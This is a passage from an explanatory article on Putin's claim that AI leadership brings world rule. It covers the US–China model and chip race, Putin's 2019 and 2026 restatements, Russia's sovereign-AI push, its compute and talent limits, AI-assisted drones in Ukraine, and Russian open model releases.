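American AI models have at times been only months ahead of Chinese ones. In September 2024 the US company OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson observed that the release proved the approach worked and showed competitors where to direct their efforts. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. In the illustration above, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.3 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 4 times as capable if it doubles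 every two months. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, topped an American leaderboard for coding, though coding is only one skill.

Some of this catching up depends on access to the leader's models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. The US company Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had done this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Rivals cannot distill a model they cannot use, and TechRadar reported in July 2026 that the US had begun restricting the release of its most powerful models, such as Mythos. The gap between released models may therefore understate the American lead.

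The US advantage in computing power is probably more durable, because chips are harder to copy than ideas. Arbel and Tokson cited the machines that print the most advanced chips as a technology whose leaders have stayed ahead for decades through huge investment and manufacturing know-how that cannot be downloaded. Prodan said that China had the infrastructure for AI but lacked the chips, while the US had the opposite problem. China's chip shortage has pushed its laboratories to make models that need less computing power.

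The US lead is least certain in adoption. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding, however, thinks the US is better at spreading important technologies. If Ding is right that adoption decides which countries rise, a lead in models and chips is not enough to show who is winning.

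The US has had the strongest AI models and chips for most of the time since Putin spoke, yet it still cannot dictate terms to China. That counts against the remark if it means that leading in AI is enough to rule the world. Its defenders can answer that AI has only recently become powerful and the American lead has been too small, but that AI could improve and the lead could grow if AI took over AI research. By that argument, a country would have to do more than lead. It would have to get far ahead, stop its rivals from copying or sabotaging its work, and keep control of what it had built.

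## Putin's later statements and Russia's record, 2019 to 2026

Putin has changed his claim about ruling the world twice since 2017. In 2019 he changed the condition from leadership in AI to a monopoly, and in November 2026 he said that having the newest AI no longer guarantees even technological superiority. In between, he talked less about who would rule the world and more about keeping Russia from depending on other countries' AI.

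### From leadership to monopoly

On 30 May 2019 Putin told a government meeting on AI that everyone understood the consequences of someone securing a monopoly in the field. He said whoever held it would become *vlastelin mira* ("ruler of the world"), the phrase he had used in Yaroslavl in 2017. When RBC summarised Putin's past statements in 2026, it gave the 2019 version rather than the 2017 one.

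The 2019 claim is easier to defend than the 2017 one, because a leader may be only a few months ahead of rivals who can copy its work, while a monopolist has no rival with comparable AI. The change also matters for a country in Russia's position. A country in third or fourth place loses if the leader rules, but if only a monopolist can rule, it can still protect itself if its own AI is good enough. Putin told the same meeting that Russia had to secure technological sovereignty in AI.

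On 10 October 2019, Putin signed Decree No. 490, which approved Russia's first national AI strategy, running to 2030. Its aims included better living standards, national security and a leading position for Russia in the world. One of its principles was technological sovereignty, defined as an adequate degree of independence, achieved partly by preferring Russian technology. The strategy covered research, data, hardware, training and regulation, and contained almost nothing about weapons.

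### Foreign AI as the danger

In November 2023 Putin called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", Reuters reported. He was speaking at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference organised by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. He complained that Western developers trained their models on Western data, so the models left out or distorted Russian culture. This was a narrower concern than a global monopoly, because foreign companies could dominate the Russian market without ruling the world or any one of them leading it in AI.

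His answer was sovereign AI, meaning models and infrastructure that a country builds and controls itself, so that no foreign power can switch them off or shape them. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, he demanded that Russia develop and train its own foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), he wanted this work to proceed without regard to foreign algorithm libraries, and he linked AI to national defence. Taken literally, that standard is very demanding, because AI developers almost everywhere, including in Russia, rely on free software such as PyTorch, which began at Facebook. Replacing these libraries would be expensive and add little security, since Russia could keep using its existing copies even if relations got worse.

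### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin returned to his 2017 remark at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, where he appeared with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. Russian outlets gave conflicting accounts of what he said. Infox.ru reported that he warned that the leading countries in AI would become masters of the world and recalled saying so ten years earlier, but RBC said in its headline that he had revised his words.

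The fullest report, from the business news agency Prime, explains the disagreement. Putin first recalled saying ten years ago (it was nine) that a country that achieved leadership in creating AI would be master of the world. He then said that the situation had changed radically, and that having even the newest generation of AI "no longer guarantees" technological superiority or lasting development. He said a country that wants to lead must also get people and autonomous systems to work together as smoothly as possible, and rebuild its management, production, economy and social services to do this. RT's Spanish service, in *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), also reported his remark that the situation had changed radically. Infox.ru, which published its story four minutes before Prime, left that remark out and so presented a recollection as a new warning.

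RBC was therefore closer to what he said, but Putin did not withdraw the remark. He changed his account of what a country needs to lead. In the quoted words, he did not deny that a country that led in this fuller sense would rule the world. The words "no longer" suggest that he thought the best technology would once have been enough, though he gave no example of a country that had gained such power from it.

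The new version resembles Jeffrey Ding's argument about adoption. It also suits Russia, which has little chance of building the most capable models but can still hope to use AI well. Putin applied it to policy, proposing to update the national strategy "in this logic", with a horizon of 2036, and to approve a national action plan (Балакирев, 2026, *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*). Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, also reported that he wanted public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly, and that he hoped AI could make up for Russia's limited population.

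Putin gave two main reasons for sovereign AI. One was that someone abroad could press a button and "everything would stop working", as Infox.ru paraphrased him. Western companies did cut off many Russian customers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the fear has some basis. But Russia can guard against a remote shut-off by running a model on its own servers, even if a foreign company trained it. His other reason was that AI trained on foreign values could shape how people think, according to Infox.ru and an RBC headline. Running a foreign model locally doesn't solve that problem, so only this second argument gives Russia much reason to train its own models.

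In remarks published by RIA Novosti, a state news agency, Putin also said that models that only answered users' requests a couple of years earlier were becoming the "brain" of AI agents, which plan work, use other devices and correct their own mistakes. Reports can easily harden his language, as the headline of another RIA Novosti story did. According to the story's summary, Putin said that AI may become an even more powerful *orudie*, or tool, for creation or for harm, including in war. The headline used *oruzhie*, or weapon, which differs from *orudie* by one letter in Russian.

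### Russia's standing in AI

A week before this speech, on 19 November, Putin made the much bolder claim that Russia had a global advantage in AI. He was speaking at a press conference after a three-way meeting with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. RT's Russian service reported the claim in a single sentence and gave no reason for it. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian weekly, reported that the leaders had discussed threats from AI. Putin may have been thinking of energy. Russia has large gas and nuclear industries, and at AI Journey he called the shortage of electricity a bottleneck for AI, according to the broadcaster Moscow 24. Energy is only one of the things AI needs, and Russia lacks several of the others.

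International comparisons do not support the claim. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from the US in 2024, 15 from China, three from France and none from Russia. The Global AI Index, from the British company Tortoise Media, ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in 2024, behind India and Brazil. Such rankings depend on the choice of measures and may miss military or secret work, but a country with a global advantage should still rank much higher.

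Unlike most countries, Russia has its own language models. The best known are Sberbank's GigaChat and those of the internet company Yandex. But some Russian developers have saved money by starting from Chinese models. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, from the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. T-Bank also built its models on Alibaba's. This is a sensible way to catch up, since Alibaba publishes the weights for anyone to use and can't take them back. However, it does not meet the standard Putin set in April 2026, and it leaves Russia reliant on Chinese companies to keep publishing good models.

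Computing power is a more serious weakness. When Putin updated the national strategy in February 2024, the new text put the combined power of Russia's supercomputers at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and set a target of 1 exaflops by 2030. An exaflops is a billion billion calculations a second. The 2022 figure closely matches the combined scores of the seven Russian machines then on the Top500 list, which tests supercomputers on high-precision arithmetic. At that precision, Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most 67 trillion calculations a second. The target for the whole country is therefore equal to

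10¹⁸ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 15,000 chips,

or perhaps 25,000 at the speeds such machines reach in practice. Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 of these chips into a single American data centre in 2024.

Official figures may understate Russia's computing power, because companies don't have to submit their machines to the list and sanctions give them a reason not to. The US restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia in February 2022, Nvidia stopped selling there, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors. Sanctions have made computing power expensive and its supply uncertain, but chips still reach Russia through other countries. Bloomberg found in trade records that one Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. That type of server holds eight AI chips, so the shipments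 could have contained nearly 9,000.

Russia has also lost skilled people. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce, although most still worked for Russian companies. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business for about $5.4 billion, kept several operations abroad and renamed itself Nebius. In 2025 Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing power in a deal worth more than $17 billion, so some of the expertise Yandex built up in Russia now serves the American AI industry.

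### The drone prediction and the war in Ukraine

Putin was largely right in 2017 about how much drones would matter in war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best with artillery. Drones decide many engagements, but soldiers still have to hold ground, and very large numbers have died doing so.

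Human operators steer most of these drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that Ukraine had bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which about 10,000, or 0.5 percent, were AI-assisted. Most of those were only partly autonomous. The operator chooses a target, and software flies the last stretch, where jamming often breaks the radio link. Bondar found that this could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which gives both armies a strong reason to adopt it. Both also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control.

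In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that at least one drone Russia had fielded, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer. The proportion of such weapons has probably grown since then, but no reliable count exists for either the Russian or the Ukrainian army.

The surrender part of the prediction has not come true. Neither side in Ukraine has run out of drones, because factories replace cheap ones by the million. A force that loses the drone contest in one area can also retreat instead of surrendering. In early 2025, Russian drone units attacked the supply road and drone crews of Ukrainian troops occupying part of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine withdrew most of these troops in March and went on fighting elsewhere.

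Individual soldiers have surrendered to drones. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken Russian prisoners using only flying drones and ground robots. This resembles the scene Putin described, but it happened at one position, not across a whole war. At the Shenzhen press conference in November 2026, almost five years into the full-scale war, Putin was still telling reporters that Russia did not want to continue the armed conflict, RT reported.

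### The offer to share

In 2017 Putin promised that Russia would share its AI know-how if it became a leader in the field. It has not become one, so he has not broken the promise. He has continued to offer cooperation, mainly to countries on good terms with Russia. In December 2024 he announced an AI alliance with partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. Soon afterwards he instructed his government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Russia is likely to gain more know-how from this work than it shares, because China is far ahead in AI.

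*Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026), a copy of an RT story, reports that in May 2026 Putin presented another initiative to unite business leaders and scientists from several countries. Vedomosti reported that at AI Journey that November, Tokayev said Kazakhstan and Russia would widen their cooperation in advanced technology.

Russian companies have shared AI more concretely. In June 2022 Yandex published the weights of YaLM 100B, then one of the largest language models anyone could download, and allowed commercial use. Sberbank later released several GigaChat models in the same way, including a very large one in November 2025. These releases are more generous than the nuclear exports Putin had compared his offer to, because foreign users can run and alter the models without buying anything from Russia. They are most useful to people working in Russian, since developers abroad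 can download stronger models from China for most other purposes.
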